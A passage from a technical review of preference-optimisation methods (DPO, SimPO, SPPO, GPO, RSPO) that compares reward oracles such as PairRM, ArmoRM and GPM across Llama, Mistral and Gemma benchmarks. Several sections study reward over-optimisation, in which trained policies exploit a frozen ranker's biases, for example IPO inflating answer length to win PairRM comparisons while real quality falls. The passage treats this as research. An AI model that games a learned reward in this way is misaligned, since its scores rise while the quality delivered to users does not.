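PairRM ranks mathematical answers badly, so its labels are a plausible cause of the loss in mathematics scores. ArmoRM ranks these answers well, and its training data include 80,000 pairs from a project on checking mathematical solutions step by step. Switching to ArmoRM recovered about a quarter of the loss, bringing DPO to 54.5% and SimPO to 55.7%. It should have recovered most of the loss if bad labels were the main cause. For IPO and RRHF, the mathematics score fell after the switch.

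The table above suggests another cause for the lower GSM8K scores, namely how far each run moved the model, regardless of the labels. With ArmoRM labels, the four loss functions with the highest LC win rates have the four lowest GSM8K scores, between 53% and 56%. KTO gained almost nothing on AlpacaEval and kept nearly all of its GSM8K accuracy.

Meng and colleagues tested this after users complained that the released Llama models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. They trained SimPO at three learning rates and evaluated the models with ZeroEval, which runs GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU without worked examples. The released model with ArmoRM labels used the highest of the three rates.

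| | LC win rate | GSM8K (ZeroEval) | MMLU (ZeroEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the learning rate recovered 19.6 of the 21.1 points lost in mathematics, while replacing PairRM with ArmoRM had recovered 4.9 of the 18.0 points lost on the standard version of the test. For mathematics, the learning rate clearly mattered more than the choice of oracle.

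Halving the learning rate also lowered SimPO's LC win rate by 9.1 points, about as much as it had gained from the new labels. At 5 × 10⁻⁷ with ArmoRM labels, SimPO scored 44.6%, practically the same as its 44.7% at twice the rate with PairRM labels. Better labels may let a team reach a given chat score with a lower, less harmful learning rate. Confirming this would require a run with PairRM labels at the lower rate, which Meng and colleagues do not report. Without that run, the 9-point gain from changing the oracle is known only at the higher rate, which damaged the model.

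The standard tests had shown only part of the damage. On the usual version of MMLU, which gives the model five worked examples first, SimPO with ArmoRM labels scored 66.5%, 0.6 points below the starting model. On ZeroEval's version, the drop was 6.8 points.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alongside SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the LC win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The lower learning rate preserved more of both scores.

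### Gemma-2-9B and the human votes

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma-2-9B-it, with ArmoRM as the oracle from the start. The LC win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO. The Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% by almost the same amount with both methods, to 58.9% with DPO and 59.1% with SimPO.

Gemma's mathematics scores did not fall. On ZeroEval's GSM8K, the starting model scored 87.4%, the DPO model 88.5% and the SimPO model 88.0%. Three learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10 × 10⁻⁷ gave much the same results, and Llama had lost 21 points at the highest of these rates. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two starting models but can't say what it is. The trade-off between chat scores and mathematics is therefore a finding about Llama-3-8B-Instruct and may not hold for other models.

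UCLA-AGI also used PairRM to train a Gemma model, *Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3*. Its model page reports LC win rates of 48.7%, 50.9% and 53.3% after the first, second and third rounds of SPPO.

| | Oracle | Training | LC win rate before | LC win rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Probably PairRM | Three rounds | 45.1% | 53.3% | 8.2 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | One pass | 51.1% | 67.8% | 16.7 |
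| SimPO | ArmoRM | One pass | 51.1% | 72.4% | 21.3 |

The ArmoRM models appear to have gained two to two and a half times as much, but this comparison is much looser than the one with Llama. UCLA-AGI doesn't name the oracle behind the SPPO model, so it has to be inferred. The SPPO code ranks answers with PairRM, but its published scripts cover only Mistral and Llama. The losses, optimisers and number of rounds also differ. Wu and colleagues measured 45.1% for the same untrained Gemma that the other team measured at 51.1%, a difference that must come from how the two teams ran the evaluation.

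The gap is at least in line with the Llama results, where DPO with ArmoRM labels gained 6.3 points more than SPPO with PairRM labels, each measured from its own team's baseline. The corresponding figure for Gemma is 8.5 points. Neither figure isolates the oracle's effect from that of the rest of the recipe.

The Gemma SimPO model also provides the only human evidence in this group of experiments. Meng and colleagues developed it using only automatic scores, then submitted it to Chatbot Arena to check those scores against users' preferences. It ranked 25th, against 36th for the original Gemma-2-9B-it, and was the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters on 16 September 2024. Users therefore preferred the trained model to the original, so its gain wasn't limited to GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

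The votes also show how much AlpacaEval overstated this 9B model's quality. Its LC win rate was 72.4%, 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%), but users ranked the 9B model below 24 others.

The team entered its best Gemma model but no counterpart trained with PairRM labels, so the votes don't show how much of the improvement came from ArmoRM. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, isolated the effect of the reward model. It used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine different reward models, changed nothing else between the runs, and compared the results through 12,190 human votes.

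## Larger preference models in the same self-play loop

SPPO works with any oracle that gives win probabilities, so a team can replace PairRM with a larger model without changing the rest of the loop. Zhang and colleagues, who include SPPO's first author, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each of four larger oracles, two built on Google's Gemma-2B-it and two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each pair consists of a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference embedding model (GPM), which they designed and which can represent cyclic preferences.

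### Comparing vectors instead of texts

GPM reads the prompt with one answer at a time and turns the answer into a vector. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers, $v = (a, b)$. To compare two answers, GPM rotates the first vector by 90 degrees and takes its inner product with the second:

$$s(y_1, y_2) = \langle R v_1, v_2 \rangle = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

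The matrix $R$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that mirroring it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping the two answers therefore exactly reverses the score's sign, and an answer always scores zero against itself. A joint ranker like PairRM can only learn these properties approximately.

If the vectors for answers A, B and C have length one and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the score is the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. That angle is 120 degrees from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, so each of these scores is 0.87 and the preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where $b$ is 1 for every answer and $a$ is a quality score, which reduces the formula to $a_1 - a_2$.

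Zhang and colleagues tried vectors of up to eight numbers per answer. GPM splits each vector into pairs, applies the same rotation to each pair and adds up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. Different pairs could in principle capture different qualities, such as correctness and style. With enough numbers per answer, GPM can reproduce any set of pairwise scores, and six are enough for SPPO's five answers.

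Processing the text takes most of the compute. GPM processes each of K answers once, and each later comparison takes a handful of multiplications. The compute it spends on text therefore grows linearly with K, while a joint ranker's grows roughly with K².

Even with this saving, the 8B GPM needs more than five times as much compute as PairRM to compare five answers when PairRM scores each pair in one order. This estimate assumes a 100-token prompt, 500-token answers, and compute proportional to parameters times tokens. Under the same assumptions, the GPM needs less compute than PairRM only from about 23 answers.

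Zhang and colleagues tested how GPM handles cycles on four small datasets built from UltraFeedback's ratings. They created the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. GPM predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model was right on 50% to 63%. Any single ranking of a three-answer cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right, so the Bradley-Terry model could not have scored much higher. The test shows that GPM can learn a cycle built into the data, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain one.

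### SPPO with four larger oracles

The table shows the results after three rounds of SPPO, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge. Wu and colleagues ran the PairRM experiment separately. The GPM accuracies are the best across four vector sizes, and PairRM's accuracy is an unweighted average over test sets.

| Oracle | RewardBench accuracy | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
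| None (starting model) | | 23.07% | 23.34% | 1,959 |
| Bradley-Terry 2B | 74.85% | 40.01% | 42.12% | 2,136 |
| GPM 2B | 82.29% | 36.06% | 45.61% | 2,498 |
| Bradley-Terry 8B | 90.56% | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| GPM 8B | 91.90% | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| PairRM 0.4B (separate run) | about 60% | 38.77% | 39.85% | 2,066 |

Zhang and colleagues label the lengths as tokens, but the values must be characters. They report 1,959 for the starting model, and two other teams measured 1,899 and 1,920 characters for the same model. A length of 1,959 tokens would be nearly 8,000 characters.

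At both sizes, GPM was more accurate on RewardBench than the Bradley-Terry model and produced a chat model with a higher raw win rate. That chat model also wrote much longer answers, by 362 characters with the 2B oracle and 437 with the 8B one, and its LC win rate was lower, by 4.0 and 3.1 points respectively. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates. They suggest that GPM may correctly rate comprehensive answers higher, and that the length correction then penalises those answers. A simpler explanation is that GPM favours length more than the Bradley-Terry model does. These results are consistent with both explanations.

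SPPO gained 15.9 LC points with PairRM, 13.0 with the 2B GPM, 16.4 with the 8B GPM, 16.9 with the 2B Bradley-Terry model and 19.5 with the 8B one, each measured from that team's own baseline. An oracle 20 times the size of PairRM therefore added at most 3.6 points to the gain.

That comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues did not run PairRM alongside their own oracles. The two experiments may differ in their training settings, and each model trains on its own random samples. When Tang and colleagues reran SPPO on Mistral with PairRM and the default settings, they got an LC win rate of 26.4% after one round, compared with the 24.8% Wu and colleagues had reported. Gaps of one or two points between separate runs therefore mean little. Even the 3.6-point gap is smaller than the 4.1-point gap between Snorkel's model and the rerun of its recipe.

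### Training on scores instead of win rates

Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so SPPO treats an answer that wins 95% of the time almost the same as one that wins 99.9% of the time. Their general preference optimization (GPO) uses the preference score instead, which is the logarithm of the odds of winning. In those two cases the score is 2.9 and 6.9. GPO averages an answer's scores against the K sampled answers and fits the log-ratio to the result:

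$$\hat{s}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y, y_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\theta(y) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\hat{s}(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues set the normalising term to zero. They argue that late in training the oracle can hardly distinguish the new policy from the old one, so the scores are close to zero. With a Bradley-Terry oracle, $\hat{s}(y)$ is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the five answers. GPO is then close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward and involves no preference cycles.

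| Oracle | GPO round 1 | GPO round 2 | GPO round 3 | SPPO round 3 | GPO length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry 2B | 34.01% | 38.90% | 42.21% | 40.01% | 2,151 |
| GPM 2B | 35.27% | 36.77% | 37.74% | 36.06% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry 8B | 36.32% | 41.79% | 40.37% | 42.55% | 1,969 |
| GPM 8B | 36.00% | 40.81% | 38.98% | 39.45% | 3,249 |

All percentages are LC win rates. After one round, GPO was two to four points ahead of SPPO with every oracle. By the third round, it was ahead only with the 2B oracles, so the claim that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO doesn't hold for the final models. Both 8B runs peaked in the second round.

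The run with the 8B GPM, the most accurate of the four oracles, ended worst. In the third round, the model's average answer grew from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, and its scores fell on all three measures. The raw win rate fell by 1.3 points, even though the judge tends to favor long answers, and the MT-Bench rating dropped from 8.13 to 7.54, below the starting model's 8.03.

Zhang and colleagues tried to control length by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. They report one round of this variant with the 2B oracles, judged by GPT-4o-mini. The LC win rates were 45.6% with GPM and 45.5% with Bradley-Terry, and they take this as a sign that normalising by length can help. But ordinary GPO had reached 55.7% and 53.2% at the same stage with the same judge, so the variant scored about ten and eight points lower, and its answers were no shorter.

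### How much did accuracy buy?

The two Bradley-Terry models allow the cleanest comparison because they share a design and a training set of about 80,000 pairs. The 8B model scored 90.56% on RewardBench, 15.7 points above the 2B model's 74.85%. Under SPPO, the policy trained with the 8B model had an LC win rate 2.5 points higher than the one trained with the 2B model, but its raw win rate was 1.2 points lower.

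Even the 2.5 points depend on the loss and the judge. When Zhang and colleagues also scored the finished models with GPT-4o-mini, the order reversed.

| Loss and judge | LC win rate, 2B oracle | LC win rate, 8B oracle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, GPT-4 Turbo | 40.01% | 42.55% | +2.5 |
| GPO, GPT-4 Turbo | 42.21% | 40.37% | −1.8 |
| SPPO, GPT-4o-mini | 66.81% | 63.71% | −3.1 |
| GPO, GPT-4o-mini | 71.75% | 62.63% | −9.1 |

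GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, and the four tests aren't independent because the lower rows re-score the models in the upper ones. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the extra accuracy helped much.

Accuracy in RewardBench's chat category predicts training gains equally poorly. The 2B Bradley-Terry model got only 67% of the ordinary chat pairs right, while PairRM got between 76% and 98% on the category's five test sets. Yet on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of ordinary requests, the model trained with the 2B oracle gained about as much as the one trained with PairRM.

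A later result from Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They regularised SPPO by penalising movement away from the original model, and mostly trained with PairRM. When they used the 8B GPM as the oracle instead, they reported an improvement of 0.44 points but didn't name the baseline. It is most naturally the same method with PairRM, which had reached an LC win rate of 43.66% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it could also be plain SPPO with the 8B GPM. If the baseline is the PairRM run, 0.44 points is far too small to distinguish from noise. Tang and colleagues conclude that a regularised run with PairRM performs about as well as SPPO with the larger oracle, while involving 8.5 billion parameters in total instead of 16 billion.

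These results are somewhat at odds with the gain from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, which raised DPO's LC win rate by 7.9 points even though ArmoRM is slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the 8B Bradley-Terry model here. ArmoRM's training on GPT-4's ratings may explain the difference, but no experiment in this group separates the effect of agreement with the final judge from that of general accuracy.

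### Why a more accurate oracle may add little

One reason is how the loop picks its pairs. RewardBench uses fixed pairs, some of them very close in quality, while SPPO trains only on the top- and bottom-ranked of five answers, where mistakes are rarer. To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose that answer quality is normally distributed and that the oracle scores each answer by its quality plus independent random noise. An oracle that orders 75% of random pairs correctly would then order about 92% of its top-and-bottom pairs correctly, and an oracle at 91% would order over 99% of them correctly. The 16-point gap in accuracy would shrink to seven or eight points in the training labels.

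The better oracle still has some advantage. In the same model, its chosen and rejected answers differ in true quality by an average of 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the weaker oracle. The assumption of independent noise also makes weak oracles look better than they are. If an oracle is biased toward long answers, picking the extremes will select the longest and shortest answers, and sampling more of them won't average the bias away.

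Benchmarks also test reward models on answers written by models other than the one being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained five reward models to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and varied the share of training pairs that Pythia itself had written. Human labels would have been expensive, so the paper treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. The reward model trained on none of Pythia's answers was right on 76% of pairs from UltraFeedback but only 59% of pairs from Pythia. The one trained entirely on Pythia's answers scored 63% and 66%. An ordinary benchmark would have favoured the first model, although it was worse at judging Pythia's answers. The paper found that reward models of this kind were poor teachers and tended to cause over-optimisation.

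Their main argument concerns something that accuracy ignores altogether, which is how far apart the oracle places the answers. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards an oracle gives to answers sampled from the model in training:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose one oracle scores five answers 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. They rank the answers identically, so they are equally accurate, but the second oracle's scores have a variance 400 times smaller. This makes the reinforcement learning objective nearly flat. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power −1/3. In this example, the bound is about seven times higher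 for the second oracle.

To test the idea, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate oracle with a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained reward models. The perfect oracle raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, some of the trained models even beat ArmoRM's uncompressed scores. Across all the oracles, the rise in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

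The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm. It rests on a handful of oracles, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, and they point out that other sets of reward models can give a different pattern. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate oracle and may then fall. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best oracle of the four also depended on the model being trained, which a single benchmark ranking can't reflect.

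How far this carries over to the PairRM experiments depends on the loss. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so compressing the scores would leave its labels unchanged. SPPO and GPO use the size of the preference, and SPPO with its usual settings behaves much like the policy-gradient methods that Razin and colleagues studied. Even there, an optimiser such as RMSProp would largely cancel compression that was uniform across prompts. Some of the proofs also assume that the model has a separate parameter for every possible answer, which no language model does. Zhang and colleagues don't report the reward variance of their four oracles, so low variance remains a possible but untested explanation for the 8B results.

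*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are poor. Its experiments start from the Tülu 3 project's 8B model before preference training. The project's own preference data relied on strong models to write good chosen answers. DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct gave an average benchmark score 0.4 points higher than DPO on the project's data. With chosen answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, although that model is worse at GSM8K than the 8B model being trained.

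If the direction of the quality difference is what matters, an oracle that gets the direction right on most pairs may already provide much of the available benefit. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* supports this only indirectly. Its pairs are weak because the answers are weak, but a weak oracle mislabels some pairs, and a reversed label teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn. The chosen answers also came from other models, so the quality gap could be wider and more consistent than it is between five attempts by one model at the same prompt.

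## Over-optimisation of PairRM and the effect of regularisation

Even if PairRM labels most pairs correctly in the first round, it may do worse in the third, because the model's answers have changed and PairRM has not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger of over-optimisation, in which a policy trained too hard against a learned reward may find answers that score highly but that people don't prefer. It cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which continued training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model.

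Iterative training with PairRM lacks two protections that helped in a controlled study. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. A 7B reward model stood in for human judgement, and a far smaller reward model, trained on its labels, supplied the reward. In each round they collected labels on the policy's new answers and retrained the small reward model, and over-optimisation shrank as the rounds went on. The most robust runs also restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Snorkel's DPO and SPPO both continue from the latest policy, and neither retrains the ranker. The models trained in this study are much smaller than 7B, though, so we can't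 infer from it how many rounds a 7B policy could train before it over-optimised.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, also assume that a learned reward is inaccurate on answers unlike its training data, but they encourage the model to explore. Their loss adds a bonus for answers that are rare in the data collected so far, so that the next round of labels covers new kinds of answers. This makes sense when a reliable judge supplies the labels, but with a frozen PairRM the bonus could push the model towards the answers that the ranker judges least accurately.

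### The best-of-16 argument

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO had not over-optimised PairRM. They used PairRM to select the best of 16 answers from each model, as in Snorkel's leaderboard entry, and for every model tested the selected answers scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than ordinary answers. Selection should not have helped if training had exhausted PairRM's useful signal or had led the model to answers that PairRM ranks incorrectly.

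| | LC win rate, one answer | LC win rate, best-of-16 | LC gain | Raw gain | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11% | 22.45% | +5.3 | +3.2 | −147 |
| Snorkel's model | 26.39% | 29.97% | +3.6 | +4.6 | −120 |
| SPPO round 1 | 24.79% | 28.71% | +3.9 | +4.3 | +46 |
| SPPO round 2 | 26.89% | 31.23% | +4.3 | +4.5 | +16 |
| SPPO round 3 | 28.53% | 32.13% | +3.6 | +3.9 | +11 |

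PairRM's picks were about as long as ordinary answers or shorter, so extra length doesn't explain the gains. The length-controlled gain is smaller after training than before, but the raw gain is slightly larger, so there is no clear sign that PairRM was becoming less useful.

A little mathematics shows what the test measures. Let $r(y)$ be PairRM's score for an answer and $q(y)$ its quality according to an independent judge. Suppose training tilts the policy $\pi$ towards high scores by an amount $a$, as in the exact solution behind DPO:

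$$\pi_a(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{a\,r(y)}, \qquad \frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[q(y)]\Big|_{a=0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(r(y),\,q(y)\big)$$

The first small step of training against PairRM improves quality if, among the answers the model already writes, those with higher PairRM scores tend to be better. Best-of-16 selection with PairRM is a rough test of this, and it improves the SPPO models' answers. This is good evidence that PairRM could still rank their better answers above their worse ones.

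The test provides much less evidence about further training. Choosing the best of 16 moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). In the first round of the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, true reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. That figure doesn't carry over to a 7B model, but it shows how small a shift best-of-16 makes. Selection can also only return answers that the model already writes fairly often, whereas training can make common an answer that the model almost never wrote before.

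Snorkel's model also passed the test, although it had lost five points on GSM8K. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and part of PairRM's training data came from GPT-4, so the test would not detect any bias that PairRM shares with the judge.

Other results in the paper look more like over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral for three rounds with IPO, a loss that pushes the gap between two answers towards a fixed target. PairRM ranked each new IPO model above the one before, and ranked the last one above the final SPPO model. Yet the LC win rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, GSM8K accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.5%, and the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. Their DPO rerun also ended with a lower LC win rate than after round one, while its PairRM score kept rising. They credit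 SPPO's better result to stronger regularisation in its update rule, but at η = 1,000 the loss restrains the model very little. They report no best-of-16 scores for the IPO models or the DPO rerun, where that test would have been most informative.

### SPPO after round three

Tang and colleagues continued their rerun of SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds, with PairRM as the oracle throughout.

| Round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
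|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38% | 27.43% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45% | 30.20% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93% | 30.11% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46% | 28.25% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The LC win rate peaks in round three, where Wu and colleagues had stopped. Rounds three to six differ by at most 1.3 points, well within the sampling error, although Tang and colleagues date the decline from round three. The clear drop comes in round seven. The raw win rate falls then too, even though the judge's bias towards long answers would normally help to keep it high. By round nine the answers were nearly twice as long as in round one.

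Three rounds was close to the best stopping point, and six more rounds brought no improvement. The original SPPO model had passed the best-of-16 test at round three, so the test is a poor guide to whether more training will help.

Three rounds use up the UltraFeedback prompts, so from round four the model must have trained on prompts it had already seen, though with newly sampled answers. Some of the later decline could therefore come from overfitting to the prompts rather than to PairRM.

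### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Each SPPO round measures change against the previous round's model, so nothing ties the policy to its starting point. RSPO, the framework that Tang and colleagues propose, adds that tie. With $\mu$ for the starting model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} + \lambda\,R(\pi_\theta, \mu)$$

The SPPO loss is unchanged, and PairRM is still the oracle. $R$ measures how far the policy in training is from the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

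Tang and colleagues mainly compare two choices of $R$. Reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)$, averages over the trained model's answers and is large when many of them are answers the starting model would hardly ever give. Forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$, averages over the starting model's answers and is large when the trained model has stopped giving them.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
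|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Trained model that drops B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Trained model that takes up C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

If C is a strange answer that PairRM happens to overrate, reverse KL is the better guard against it.

Both KL divergences have to be estimated from sampled answers. For reverse KL, Tang and colleagues use the average squared log-ratio between the trained and starting models, taken over the current model's answers. For forward KL they implemented two estimates. One samples new answers from the starting model and computes the divergence directly. The other, used for the forward KL results below, needs only the current model's answers and averages $\mu(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, clipped at 10 to prevent huge updates. They also tried a chi-squared divergence and a mixture of forward and reverse KL.

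The convergence theorem concerns a modified game in which each player is penalised for its distance from the starting model. This game has a unique equilibrium, and the latest policy converges to it at a geometric rate, whereas SPPO's guarantee covers only an average over all rounds. The penalty must be at least as strongly curved as negative entropy. Reverse KL and chi-squared meet this condition but forward KL alone doesn't, which is one reason for the mixture. The proof also assumes exact updates and answers drawn from the policy being updated. One statement of the theorem also requires the step size η to be no larger than the penalty weight λ, but SPPO's default η is 1,000 and the largest λ used with reverse KL is 1.

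The equilibrium also depends on PairRM. Tang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of regularisation with a toy game in which the learned preferences are wrong and a well-tuned penalty stops the policy near the true equilibrium. They placed the true equilibrium between the starting point and the false equilibrium, so pulling the policy back towards the start was bound to help. Only experiments can show whether the same arrangement holds for 7B chat models.

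### Results with the penalty

The table gives Mistral's results after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more varied answers.

| Penalty | LC win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53% | 0.758 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 30.09% | 0.760 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.1 | 29.97% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 34.21% | 0.691 |
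| Forward KL, λ = 0.1, and reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 35.44% | 0.714 |

The mixture also raised the raw win rate from 31.0% to 38.3%. Its responses averaged 2,286 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO. The LC gain of 6.9 points is about three times the standard error of a difference between two models, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The gain is also larger than the gap between Snorkel's model and the DPO rerun.

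Most of the improvement came from reverse KL, which raised win rates and diversity. Strengthening it made answers longer, while strengthening forward KL made them shorter but did little for the win rate. The extra 1.2 points from mixing the two may be noise. When Tang and colleagues cut the forward weight in the mixture from 0.1 to 0.01, the LC win rate fell to 32.2%, below the result with no forward penalty.

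Other benchmarks give weaker support. On MT-Bench the mixture scored 7.75 against SPPO's 7.59, a small difference on a test that barely separates these models. On Arena-Hard it scored 22.9% against 19.2% for SPPO, but the 19.2% is a new measurement of the released SPPO model. Wu and colleagues had reported 23.3% for that model, which is slightly above the mixture's score.

The other starting models responded as follows, with figures after round three.

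| Starting model | Penalty | LC win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 38.77% | 2,066 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 43.66% | 2,504 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 36.64% | 1,948 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Both | 41.84% | 2,465 |
| Gemma-2 | None | 50.54% | 2,471 |
| Gemma-2 | Reverse KL, λ = 0.1 | 51.83% | 2,443 |

On Llama, the forward KL penalty lowered the score by two points, and the mixture did worse than reverse KL alone, so the best setting for Mistral isn't the best for every model.

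Tang and colleagues call the Gemma model "Gemma-2-2B-IT" throughout, but its scores seem too high for a 2B model. Its three SPPO rounds gave 43.7%, 49.2% and 50.5%, close to the 48.7%, 50.9% and 53.3% that UCLA-AGI reported for the 9B Gemma. A 2B model at 50.5% would be about level with the untrained 9B version. The model was probably the 9B one, though they give no starting score to confirm this. Either way, a gain of 1.3 points is within the noise, so the evidence for the penalty comes from Mistral and Llama.

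### Did the penalty prevent over-optimisation?

Tang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that PairRM is unreliable on unfamiliar answers and that the penalty keeps the model away from them. Several of their results fit this explanation poorly.

SPPO was still improving on both Mistral and Llama in round three, when the regularised models scored five to seven points higher, so the decline that the penalty is supposed to prevent had not begun. The tables for the regularised models end at that round, so they don't show whether the penalty prevents the later decline.

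On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the regularised Mistral model won 57% of PairRM comparisons against the SPPO model, so by this measure the penalty made training against PairRM more effective. This also fits poorly with the idea that the penalty stops the model from exploiting the ranker, since such a model should win fewer PairRM comparisons in exchange for real quality.

The regularised models don't appear to have stayed closer to their starting points. Llama's answers grew by 605 characters with reverse KL regularisation and by 167 without it. Mistral's Self-BLEU fell from 0.747 to 0.691 between rounds one and three with reverse KL, but hardly changed under plain SPPO. Tang and colleagues don't report the KL divergence, which would directly measure how far each model had moved from its starting point.

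The penalty seems weak, judging by the loss. RSPO is meant to leave SPPO's settings unchanged. With η = 1,000 and a reverse KL weight of λ = 0.5, the loss in effect subtracts λ/η, or 0.0005 of a win, for each nat of distance from the starting model. For a model 100 nats away, the penalty would equal only five percentage points of win rate. In round one, where the previous model and the starting model are the same, the penalty has the same effect as lowering η from 1,000 to 667, and Wu and colleagues had found that even η = 100 gave a similar final win rate. The first-round scores are consistent with a weak penalty, at 25.5% with reverse KL, against 24.8% and 26.4% in the two teams' SPPO runs.

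A weak penalty could still matter later. SPPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and these changes largely cancel for the wording and style the answers share. If both answers have become more probable than they were under the starting model, the penalty lowers the probability of both, so its effects on what they share add up. That would spread probability over other answers, as the Self-BLEU scores suggest, and give PairRM more varied answers to choose between in the next round. This is a plausible explanation of the gains that doesn't involve over-optimisation, but nobody has tested it.

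The improvement from regularisation was smaller under a second automatic judge. Tang and colleagues scored the Mistral models with ArmoRM, which gave Snorkel's model 0.706, SPPO 0.716 and the best regularised (RSPO) model 0.719. The gain from SPPO to RSPO was thus less than a third of the gain from Snorkel's model to SPPO, whereas on AlpacaEval it was more than three times as large. The two judges may be sensitive to different things, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat the seven-point gain on AlpacaEval as a measure of general quality.

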